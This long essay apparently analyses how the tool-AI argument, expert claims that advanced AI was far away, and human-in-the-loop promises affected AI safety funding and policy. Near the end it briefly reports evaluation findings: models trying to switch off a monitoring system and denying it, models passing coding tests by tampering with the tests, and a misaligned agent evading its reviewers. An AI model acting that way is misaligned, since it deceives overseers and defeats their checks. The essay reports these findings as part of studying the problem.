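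*Tools want to become agents* argues that if you ask a tool AI for the best plan that uses everything you own, the plan may well be to put the AI to work as an agent, because a very capable AI is one of the things you own.

Events since 2012 have supported the replies more than the argument, though a donor at the time could not have known about them. Karnofsky was partly right, because the first widely used general-purpose systems were chatbots, which mostly answered questions and left users to act on the answers. Companies then began turning them into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that companies do this because users want agents, and adds that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like one. Many of the AI experts in the 2025 survey described earlier still saw AI as a controllable tool.

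### Silent experts

The tool argument was secondary in Karnofsky's thinking. According to his 2016 account, he believed in 2012 that an important subject ought to have recognised experts, yet hardly anyone who looked like an expert on AI endorsed the Singularity Institute's ideas. He thought the most likely explanation was that the experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them. The tool distinction was his best guess at what those counterarguments were.

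Without the guess, the rest of his reasoning would still have led him to withhold the money. He would have gone on believing that the experts had a good answer, without knowing what it was. He had believed this since 2007, when he first heard of the institute. He disagreed with its assumption that advanced AI would consist of agents, but until about mid-2011 he didn't think the disagreement mattered, because he felt unqualified to judge.

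The older documents support Karnofsky on this. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. He didn't mention tool AI there or in his notes of a February 2011 interview with the institute's staff. He told the staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that unfriendly AI could threaten human existence, but it bothered him that the people who ought to know better mostly ignored their arguments.

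By 2012 he had tried the tool argument on the institute's supporters and found their answers weak, while friends in technical fields often found the idea intuitive. After years of deferring to experts he had never heard from, he now had an objection he was willing to defend in public, and that may have made him slower to reconsider.

| Date | What happened | What Karnofsky then thought |
|---|---|---|
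| 2007 | He hears of the Singularity Institute's ideas | The subject deserves attention, but experts probably have an answer |
| February 2011 | He interviews the institute's staff | They may have neither the right team nor the right approach |
| Mid-2011 | He discusses tools with Tallinn and others | The tool distinction could be the missing answer |
| May 2012 | He publishes his objections | GiveWell should not recommend the institute |
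| 2013 | He moves to San Francisco and meets more machine-learning researchers | Their colleagues seem uninterested, without definite reasons |
| June 2014 | His staff are five months into an investigation | The field is probably neglecting something useful |
| Later in 2014 | Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gets a serious reception | The tool distinction looks less important |
| Early 2015 | His colleagues attend a conference on AI risk | The strong hidden counterarguments don't exist |
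| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy makes its first AI safety grant | Tools may still come before agents |

Karnofsky doesn't credit Yudkowsky's reply, or anyone else's, with changing his mind. The biggest change was in how he interpreted the experts' silence. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack *Superintelligence*, because its message was close to what the institute had been saying for years. But the book got a good deal of positive attention, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and the criticisms struck Karnofsky as weak. He didn't see a single AI researcher use an argument like his, and somebody surely would have if the experts had been silently thinking of the tool distinction.

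He had guessed that programmers could usually make an algorithm's workings visible, but deep learning made that look doubtful. He had also guessed that tools would be easier to build than agents, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, made him doubt that too. So he moved towards Yudkowsky's view on the point about Netflix, though he still saw some potential in tools.

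Open Philanthropy's leader still took a weaker form of the tool AI argument seriously when the organisation made its first AI safety grant. The organisation's 2015 review of the cause listed, among the reasons for uncertainty, the possibility that advanced AI systems that weren't agents would arrive first and change the situation. But the review concluded that the stakes were large enough to justify preparing. This suggests that the argument alone had never been enough to stop the leader from funding the work.

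### His other reasons

Some of his doubts concerned the institute itself. At the time of the February 2011 interview, its president was working on a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts that would make sense of the research on subjects such as diet and nutrition. Yudkowsky was turning his essays on rationality into books. Karnofsky recalls that the staff thought it realistically possible that they would build the first advanced AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else. He wanted to see patents, publications or a commercial product in a harmless area such as speech recognition. The staff worried that publishing knowledge useful for building AI could be dangerous.

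Endorsements were a separate problem. The institute could name Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel as supporters. Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and hadn't found one. Karnofsky thought this helpful and arranged to speak to him, but it counted for less than an endorsement from a leading AI researcher would have. In 2012 Karnofsky also complained that he had seen no statement from Thiel endorsing the institute's specific views.

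He also distrusted an argument that many of the institute's supporters made, which was that with so much at stake, donors should prefer it to every other charity even if it would almost certainly fail. He called this Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is large enough, any probability above zero gives handing over the wallet a higher expected value than keeping it. The institute's staff rejected this kind of argument too. Karnofsky learned only later that they and the researchers at Oxford generally expected to show that the dangerous scenarios had a probability of at least 1%, and sometimes at least 10%.

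Each of these doubts would have existed even if nobody had thought of tool AI. Open Philanthropy also wasn't ready to make large grants of this kind. In 2011 GiveWell recommended charities with proven, cost-effective programmes. It didn't announce GiveWell Labs, the project that became Open Philanthropy, until September of that year. The new organisation spent 2013 to 2015 choosing its causes.

The same search led Open Philanthropy to biosecurity and farm animal welfare. It didn't settle on them until about the same time as AI safety, although the tool argument has no bearing on either. Open Philanthropy might have moved faster on AI safety without the argument, because Karnofsky had been discussing the cause since 2007. But a funder that took until 2015 to settle on biosecurity probably wouldn't have begun a serious AI programme in 2012. The comparison is imperfect because the enthusiasts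 for all three causes came from the same community, and Karnofsky's doubts about that community may have slowed all three.

### How much money?

Just over three years passed between the post and the first grant. The effect of any delay on funding can be estimated as the amount Open Philanthropy would have given by 2015 if it had started in 2012.

A low estimate is $1.5 million in total, assuming that the Singularity Institute was the only possible recipient and could have roughly doubled its spending of about $500,000 a year.

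For a high estimate, assume that Open Philanthropy's actual early grants would have come three years sooner. It gave $1.19 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. (Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put its total by that October at around $7.5 million, which fits.) Using the 2017 total for the third year would bring in the $30 million grant to OpenAI, a company that didn't exist until the end of 2015. Repeating the 2016 figure instead gives

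$1.19m + $6.56m + $6.56m = $14.3m.

Both totals count the losses from the whole delay. The tool AI argument caused only part of that delay, so both have to be multiplied by the fraction it caused.

| Share due to the tool argument | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.15m | $1.4m |
| 25% | $0.4m | $3.6m |
| 50% | $0.75m | $7.2m |
| 100% | $1.5m | $14.3m |

A share of 25% can mean that the argument caused nine months of the delay, or that there was a one-in-four chance it caused the whole delay. The multiplication fits the second meaning better, because giving grows over time in the high estimate, so nine months at the start would be worth less than nine months later.

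The tool AI argument seems to account for a tenth to a quarter of the delay. Half would be too much, because the argument appeared four years after he first declined to support the institute, and he still partly believed it when the grants began. Zero would be too low, because he thought the argument strong enough to publish at length, and without it he might have started to question AI researchers before January 2014. The wait to question them was probably the most avoidable part of the delay. He could easily have tested his theory about silent experts by asking them, and when he and his colleagues finally did, they gave it up in about a year.

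The choice between the low and high estimates matters more than the share, and it depends on how much more money the institute could have used. At the February 2011 interview, the staff had no immediate plans for more money. They had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, and said that a later project to build a safe AI might cost several million dollars a year. In May, Tallinn told Karnofsky that the institute seemed to have enough money for what it was doing. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's examination of the institute's tax filings, found a surplus in every year but 2008, including 2009, when the institute reported losing $118,803 to theft.

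In January 2012, Karnofsky wrote that the institute's representatives had begun to suggest that they could use more money but hadn't said how. That June, a month after his post, *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* offered donors a series of proposals with cost estimates. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* argued that no organisation had the staff, expertise or money to produce much research, and that the field was therefore far from diminishing returns. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute could also have hired more people, at about $200,000 for a two-year research post.

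Even so, the low estimate is closer to what the field could have used in 2012. The main recipients of the 2015 and 2016 grants, the Future of Life Institute and Russell's centre at Berkeley, didn't exist then. A determined funder might have helped to create something like them, but Russell hadn't yet taken up the cause in public, and the 2015 research competition depended on Elon Musk's money. It is also hard to place millions of dollars in research grants before anyone has written down the problems. As late as October 2013, Yudkowsky said his next task was to describe a set of open problems as quickly as he could, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook (Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013).

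Tallinn heard the tool AI argument before almost anyone else, rejected it and became a major donor to MIRI. Yet AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* found that in 2014 nearly all the work was still at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which spent $1.75 million between them. A rich and fully persuaded donor therefore wasn't enough to make the field large, but Tallinn had much less money than Open Philanthropy's donors, so his case doesn't show what they could have achieved.

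If Open Philanthropy had doubled the field's 2014 spending for three years, it would have added $5.25 million. A quarter of that, about $1.3 million, is a reasonable upper guess for how much funding the tool argument delayed. The money was still there in 2015, so the harm came from the delay. In a field of two small institutes, a few extra researchers in 2012 could have mattered a good deal by 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme.

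This leaves out other donors who read the post. Karnofsky advised people who cared about existential risk to put their money into a fund earmarked for the cause and wait for better organisations. If a tenth of the institute's income had gone to such a fund instead, the institute would have lost $50,000 to $70,000 a year. But Luke Muehlhauser, its director at the time, saw a draft of the post and conceded that many of the complaints about the institute's past competence were correct. The institute later became better organised, which Karnofsky gives as one of the lesser reasons he changed his mind. His criticism may have helped it improve and made donors more willing to support it, although those complaints had little to do with the tool AI argument.

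Karnofsky doesn't think he was irrational. He had heard and understood the opposing arguments, and says it took new evidence to change his mind. He also grants that other people had studied the question better with a similar amount of effort. As a result, he is now less inclined to treat experts' failure to endorse an unusual idea as evidence against it.

### Tool AI as a research programme

In 2012, the idea of tool AI was a reason to give less to safety research. Safety researchers have since adopted the idea, and donors have funded their work on it.

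Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, published *Reframing Superintelligence* at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2019. The report describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task such as translating a document, designing a circuit or testing a program. One service is developing new services, since AI research is also a set of tasks that companies could automate piece by piece. In this way, the collection could eventually do almost anything a person can, without containing a single agent with long-term goals of its own. This extends Karnofsky's answer about self-improvement, in which a tool helps make a better tool.

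*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as saying that he assumes, rather than disputes, the importance of the older concerns about agents. In his model, people can still build agents if they choose, and they have very capable services to help them do it. The essay likewise argues that anyone who can make a safe system out of tools can probably use the same methods to make a dangerous agent.

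Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has gone further and founded a non-profit to build a non-agent. LawZero opened in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. Its main project is a system called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. The system is meant to have no goals in the world. It could help scientists, or check AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

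Karnofsky expected advanced AI to be a tool by default, because that was how software worked. On that view, ordinary engineering would produce a safe non-agent, leaving donors little to fund. Bengio thinks companies are heading towards agents and that producing anything else will take deliberate research. If a safe non-agent is difficult to build and the market won't supply it, there is a strong case for a grant.

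Branwen's objection still applies. A company that finds a non-agent too slow can attach Tallinn's master program to it or buy an agent from someone else. Using Scientist AI as a check on agents partly avoids this problem, because that plan allows for companies building them. But the companies would have to install the check and put up with it blocking some of their agents' actions.

LawZero's first donors included Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, who had been on opposite sides of the tool AI argument in 2012. LawZero's $30 million is about 25 times Open Philanthropy's first AI safety grant and twice the high estimate of the three-year delay's total cost.

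## Did the belief that advanced AI was far away keep researchers and governments out?

The belief kept some researchers away from AI safety, but many others seem never to have given the subject much thought. Its effect on the American government is easier to trace. In October 2016 the White House advised that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on policy. Federal planners called for research on long-term AI safety that same month, but the National Science Foundation, a major funder of academic computer science, didn't open a dedicated safety programme until February 2023. A philanthropic funder paid a quarter of the programme's cost.

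It was reasonable in 2015 to think that advanced AI was decades away, but less so for the government to conclude that safety research could wait, because it was also arguing that distant goals need early research.

### What the experts said

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the field's long-term future. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The subgroup that considered these questions suggested telling people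 how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

The panel's members thought more research on verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable, and some wanted to define what an intelligence explosion would be. But they saw no hurry. According to the co-chairs, AI researchers openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

Both co-chairs soon paid the subject more attention. About five years later, Selman wrote in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were at last starting to see and hear. Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year study of AI (AI100). His framing memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), listed loss of control among the topics and asked what research would help, although he expected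 the harm from adopting AI too slowly to outweigh the concerns people had raised. The panel's reassurance didn't stop its own leaders from returning to the question, but it may have had more effect on researchers who knew only that the experts were comfortable.

In February 2015, Andrew Ng, another member of the panel and then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told an interviewer that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he saw no path from the software of the day to anything malevolent, and he thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. His example was that translation programs had read far more text than any person could in a lifetime and still translated worse. He thought dangerous AI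 might be hundreds or thousands of years away, didn't know how to work on it productively, and worried more about jobs.

This is unusually direct evidence, because Ng, a prominent researcher, said he didn't work on safety because advanced AI was far away. But he is only one person, and he might have kept building speech recognition whatever he believed.

Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne (2017), in *AI's Promise and Risks*, quoted it as the opposing view to an open letter about autonomous weapons. The letter's signatories wanted the United Nations to ban these weapons, a much nearer problem than superintelligence.

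*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), came out in September 2016 and found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It was meant partly to help researchers and their funders set priorities, and it recommended more money for research on fairness, security, privacy and the effects of AI on society. But the overseeing committee had asked the panel about life in a typical North American city up to 2030, so the finding is little evidence about 2040. A funder who read only the summary could easily have missed that limit.

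Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and helped write the AI100 report, made the case to a wider public that same month in an *MIT Technology Review* article titled *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. He had asked fellows of AAAI when they expected superintelligence, and 80 replied. None expected it within 10 years, six expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 expected it later, and 20 said never. He didn't ask whether they thought it would be dangerous. A researcher who expected superintelligence in 30 years, and thought that making it safe would take all 30, would have given the same answer as one who wasn't worried.

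Many of these statements came from the same people. Five of the 17 people who wrote the AI100 report, including Etzioni and the chair, Peter Stone, are listed as participants in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. So are Ng and four of the seven members of the committee that oversaw AI100. A government official who counted the panel, the interview, the survey and the report as four independent opinions would have been too confident.

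### How researchers treated the subject

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who works on AI safety, was starting his PhD as the field took shape. He remembers people openly mocking the field at first, then becoming more polite from about 2016. When strangers at conferences asked what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They would call this cool and describe their own work on computer vision or another subject. If he asked whether they were worried, they would say not really, because they mostly thought about their own research. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult.

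Krueger thinks that most researchers believed real AI was too far off to matter. He also recalls reasons that didn't depend on how far away it was. Colleagues dismissed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's arguments as mere philosophy, and some wrote off Stuart Russell as belonging to an earlier era of AI. Deep learning had only just started to work after years of neglect, and its leaders were reluctant to hear that success might be dangerous.

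Krueger's account is one participant's memory, about ten years on, and he had hoped at the time that his colleagues would change their minds. Ng, a sceptic interviewed in the same years, supports Krueger's main point, saying that most of the people he talked to didn't think the field was on a path to sentience or consciousness. But Krueger thought researchers were avoiding an awkward subject, while Ng thought they knew the technology and were tired of hearing about it from people who didn't.

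Other researchers were less settled than either man suggests. In *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?*, Rahtz (2017) wrote that two years in the field had brought "a persistent sense of unease", which he had picked up from economists, philosophers and the media. Selman's slides also suggest a different obstacle, since he wrote that more AI researchers now thought human-level AI was approaching but had no consensus on what to do about it. The biologists of 1975 could ban certain experiments and contain the rest. AI researchers had no equivalent measures, so even those who stopped believing that advanced AI was far away could still have no obvious project to start.

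The conversations Krueger describes sound more like inattention than a considered judgement about timing, and Karnofsky's talks with researchers in early 2016 left a similar impression. The belief that advanced AI was far away probably helped make this inattention respectable. A student who wondered about safety could find some of the most senior people in the field saying that it was too early, and would not have lost their respect by choosing computer vision instead.

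### The White House and the research budget

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House published on 12 October 2016, puts general AI at least decades away. The council defined general AI as a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. In a covering letter, two senior officials called such a system "very unlikely" within 20 years. The council's technology committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

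The committee reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. These were to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. This reasoning is plausible for regulating drones or self-driving cars, but it works badly for research budgets, because a government that took the fears seriously would want to spend much more on alignment than one that didn't.

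Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, criticised the report for understating what was coming and suspected that the officials knew better but didn't want to alarm the public. A sceptical contributor to Cato Unbound's *AI May Teach Us Many Lessons… When It Arrives* (2018) wanted governments to do even less. The contributor thought it far too soon to form any policy on AI, because general intelligence was so far away that nobody could tell what form it would take.

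The White House view didn't keep safety out of the government's research plans. A companion document, NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, makes the safety and security of AI systems one of its strategies. (NITRD is the federal programme that coordinates computing research.) One passage, on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", considers software that substantially rewrites itself. It calls for research on:

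- systems that check their own behaviour against their designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- methods for inferring what users value
- values that provably survive self-modification.

Safety therefore had official approval from 2016 onward. The government revised the plan in 2019, and the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) reaffirmed the existing strategies. But safety lacked a funded programme. NSF's first programme dedicated to AI safety, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $10 million a year for two years, part of it covered by a $5 million grant from Open Philanthropy. The annual amount was less than 1% of the roughly $1.1 billion the government spent on unclassified AI research in 2015.

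NSF asked for ways to establish that a system is safe even in conditions its designers had never tested. It welcomed work on reverse-engineering the internal logic of models, and it counted "competently achieving unintended objectives" as a failure, which is close to the central worry about alignment. In October 2023 it announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. Nine concern robots, vehicles, power systems or general methods for making learning systems reliable. The other two, one led from Harvard and one from UCLA and Illinois, concern generative AI, and a narrow definition of safety research might include only those two. NSF has since archived the programme.

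It took more than six years to get from the plan to the programme. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a post announcing the call, describes a year of negotiation and calls Open Philanthropy's support essential. The talks must have begun well before the release of ChatGPT, so public alarm didn't start them. NSF seems to have been willing to act once somebody brought it a proposal and some of the money. If so, the main obstacle before 2022 may have been that nobody had done this. The new administration that took office three months after the White House report had its own priorities, which may also have contributed to the delay.

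The belief could still have affected NSF indirectly, through the academics it relies on to propose and review projects. Academics who thought advanced AI was far away would have had little reason to ask for a safety programme. Showing that the belief caused the gap would require more direct evidence, such as an official's account of turning down a programme because there was no rush.

The size of the gap is easier to estimate than its cause. If NSF had started in the 2017 financial year and continued at $10 million a year, it would have spent $60 million by the time the real programme opened. If it had run only two rounds, as it eventually did, it would have spent $20 million. If the belief accounts for a quarter of the gap, which is a guess, it delayed or displaced between $5 million and $15 million. Even $5 million is well above the roughly $1.3 million that the tool AI argument might have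 delayed at Open Philanthropy. But most of the money would probably have gone to robots and vehicles, as it did in 2023.

### When does it pay to start early?

People who agreed that advanced AI was far away could still disagree about when to start preparing for it. *Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a policy paper held by the University of Cambridge, accepts that the technology was a long way from human-level intelligence, but argues for starting at once because the stakes are too high for trial and error. It suggests cheap measures such as regular conferences, more research, planning for different scenarios and better forecasting.

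Whether early work is worthwhile depends on roughly four quantities:

p × r × V > C

Suppose there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI arrives before a later programme could finish its work, and a 20% chance that research done now will still apply when it arrives. Early research so has a 2% chance of mattering, and a $60 million programme is worthwhile if its results would then prevent more than $3 billion of harm. These numbers are invented, but they show that a government could have good reason to pay for some early research even if it thought the work would probably be wasted.

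Ng's argument amounts to saying that both p and r were close to zero. The Mars comparison makes a low p seem obvious because a planet fills up slowly, so settlers would notice the crowding generations before it became a crisis and could start work then. Advanced AI might arrive with less warning. Selman observed that researchers hadn't predicted the success of deep learning and that many had moved away from neural networks beforehand. After that, researchers had no strong reason to expect that they would predict the next big advance.

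The White House hoped to get its warning by watching for milestones. This works only if researchers can finish the safety work between the milestone and the danger. The government's own research plan noted that the path from a first concept to a successful product often takes decades, and gave deep learning as an example. The White House report put the time from laboratory to mature industry at 15 years or more for major advances in computer science. Officials used these delays to argue for funding AI research early. If safety research also takes 15 years or more, a government that expects general AI in 25 years can wait at most ten years before starting, and less if its forecast might be wrong.

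The case for waiting is stronger when it comes to r. Many of the most useful safety experiments needed models that didn't exist in 2015, and researchers who started then risked studying the wrong systems. This is a good reason to delay expensive experiments, but a weaker reason to delay training people or identifying the problems, since both keep some of their value when the technology changes.

Some of the early work has remained useful. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and five colleagues, appeared in June 2016, a little over a year after Ng said he didn't know how to work on the subject productively. It describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so might switch off its own vision. The White House report quoted this example of what researchers call reward hacking. Researchers now study the same problem in language models, some of which have passed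 coding tests by tampering with the tests instead of fixing the program. Early safety work on training models with human feedback has also remained useful. The 2016 plan's goal of values that provably survive self-modification has so far been less useful for language models.

### The forecasts, ten years on

Given the AI systems of 2015, it was reasonable to doubt that advanced AI was near. The best image-recognition programs had cut their error rate on a popular test from 26% to 3.5% in four years, slightly below the human error rate, but each program did only one job. Earlier predictions about AI had also been too optimistic. The White House report cites a 1957 prediction that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, when it actually took 40.

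Yet the report's own evidence doesn't support the confidence of its covering letter. The report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who replied gave human-level AI at least an even chance by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" by 2036. It also cites a review in which technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip. Together, these findings suggest that nobody knew when human-level AI would arrive.

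Half of the 20 years have passed, and the forecast hasn't strictly failed, but AI has started to reach the milestones that the White House wanted to watch for. One was a program that could learn to translate English into Spanish and then apply what it had learned to translating Chinese into French, or to writing poetry in Russian, all of which ordinary chatbots do.

AI100's description of the field has aged worse. Its panel wrote that each application needed years of focused research and "careful, unique construction". In 2023 Google DeepMind built a robot controller, RT-2, by adapting a model trained on text and images from the web. RT-2 could follow some instructions that its robot training hadn't covered. The same kind of model also writes software and proves theorems.

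Ng expected any danger to come from sentient or evil machines, which may be why it seemed so distant to him. In December 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that some models had tried to switch off a monitoring system that interfered with their assigned goal. One of them, OpenAI's o1, often denied its actions when questioned. The researchers had designed the tests to bring out such behaviour, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary use. But the models didn't need to be sentient or malicious to do this, and the tests came less than ten years after Ng's interview.

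None of this makes Ng's decision about his own career unreasonable. One researcher can leave a distant problem to others, as most researchers should with most problems. The American government was in a different position, because it was paying for AI research on behalf of the whole country. It could have spent 1% of its 2015 AI research budget on safety research without changing the rest. That would have been $11 million a year, roughly what NSF's programme eventually offered.

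## Has the promise of a human in the loop taken the place of safety research?

The promise of a human in the loop has probably not replaced safety research to any large extent, at least in funding. The American military promised human judgement over its autonomous weapons in 2012 and later paid for research to help people understand AI systems, some of which has been useful for alignment. The promise seems to have done more damage by letting governments adopt automated systems without checking whether human supervisors could catch the systems' mistakes, which they often can't.

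The promise of a human in the loop implies less need for safety research if it is a forecast that people will stay in charge of AI whatever happens. But if it is a requirement that they stay in charge, it is a reason for more research, because somebody has to work out how to meet it.

### What governments have promised

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers to let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody had to approve each attack, so this wasn't quite a human in the loop. Under the directive, commanders could use weapons that chose their own targets to defend crewed bases and ships against sudden attacks, as long as a person supervised the weapons and they didn't target people. Most other lethal weapons of this kind needed approval from three senior officials, once before development and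 again before use.

The department revised the directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase about human judgment. An official quoted on DoD ManTech, a Defense Department website, called the update "a clarification, not a major change". According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the phrase had been central to the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, so changing it would have been very significant. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had missed a chance to clear up the old directive's ambiguities.

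The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) changed some details of the 2012 policy. Relevant staff must now be able to audit and explain a weapon's technology and data. Defending drones and uncrewed ships has been added to the uses that skip the senior review. In 2012 the department promised that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, but in 2023 it promised only "sufficient confidence" that they would.

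Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers, schools, banks and the police use to make decisions about people. Companies must design these systems so that a supervisor can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. Supervisors must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If a system identifies somebody remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people usually have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

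None of this applies yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing it took effect six days earlier, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, which represents Europe's leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products. Europe had made human oversight a legal duty before settling how companies should provide it. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies access to technical standards and guidelines before the rules applied.

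American officials are making similar promises about AI in government. Spatola (2026) notes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that both the White House's recent AI policy framework and new state legislation include human review. He calls the logic "intuitive and politically reassuring" but doubts that it works.

### How often people catch the mistakes

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people with whatever they couldn't automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

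People are bad at monitoring automated systems and at taking over from them. Earlier research had shown that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. The skills needed to take over fade without practice, and the operator needs them most when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

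*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured automation bias in 27 radiologists. Each radiologist sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what they thought was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was correct 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%.

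The radiologists had more reason than usual to be suspicious, because a real system that was wrong on 12 of 40 scans would soon lose its users' trust. But people may be less careful in an experiment, where a wrong answer harms nobody.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. This is a bad sign for the promise that people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

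Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 of these policies. Some ban fully automated decisions, some preserve officials' freedom to overrule the algorithm, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that people can't do the checking these policies expect of them, and that explaining the algorithm's output to them doesn't solve the problem. He also argues that the policies create a "false sense of security", because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the official who is supposed to catch its errors. He proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

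### Why review gets harder as AI improves

A fast system may leave its supervisor almost no time to decide. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. According to the British inquiry, Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and to trust the system.

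Reliability causes a different problem, because mistakes become too rare to hold anyone's attention. Here are two systems with invented numbers:

| | Early system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per day | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that are mistakes | 5% | 0.1% |
| Mistakes per day | 50 | 100 |
| Share of mistakes that reviewers catch | 80% | 20% |
| Mistakes that get through | 10 | 80 |
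| Reviewers needed, at one minute per decision | 2 | 208 |

The later system is fifty times more reliable, but eight times as many mistakes get past its reviewers each day. It is still much safer per decision, since nobody catches a mistake in 0.08% of cases, compared with 1% for the early system. But nearly all of that safety comes from the system itself, because without reviewers the figure would rise only to 0.1%. As AI systems improve, safety therefore depends more on how developers build them, the subject of alignment research, and less on the people checking their decisions.

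Deferring to a good system is also reasonable. Suppose a system gets 99% of yes-or-no decisions right and its reviewer gets 90% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The two will disagree on about 11% of cases, and the system will be right in 11 of every 12 disagreements. A sensible reviewer who learns this will stop overruling the system, and will then let through every mistake it makes.

These calculations assume that mistakes are accidental. If an agent with the wrong goal avoided the mistakes its reviewer would notice, the reviewer's record of catching ordinary errors would be weak evidence that they could catch the agent's other mistakes.

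### Where the research money went

The clearest example of research in keeping with the promise of a human in the loop is the Explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It started in 2017 and funded about a dozen teams over four years. DARPA wanted people who work with AI systems to understand them, know when to trust them and manage them effectively. One typical method highlights the parts of a photograph that most influenced a program's answer, so that an analyst can see whether the answer depended on a tank or on the trees behind it.

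Some of this money supported research that now counts as alignment. The programme helped fund David Bau and colleagues at MIT, who found individual units in image networks that responded to things such as trees or doors, then switched those units off to see what changed. Bau later studied how language models work. Safety grants specifically for interpretability are tiny compared with the amount of published work, so other funders, probably including military and university programmes, must have paid for most of it.

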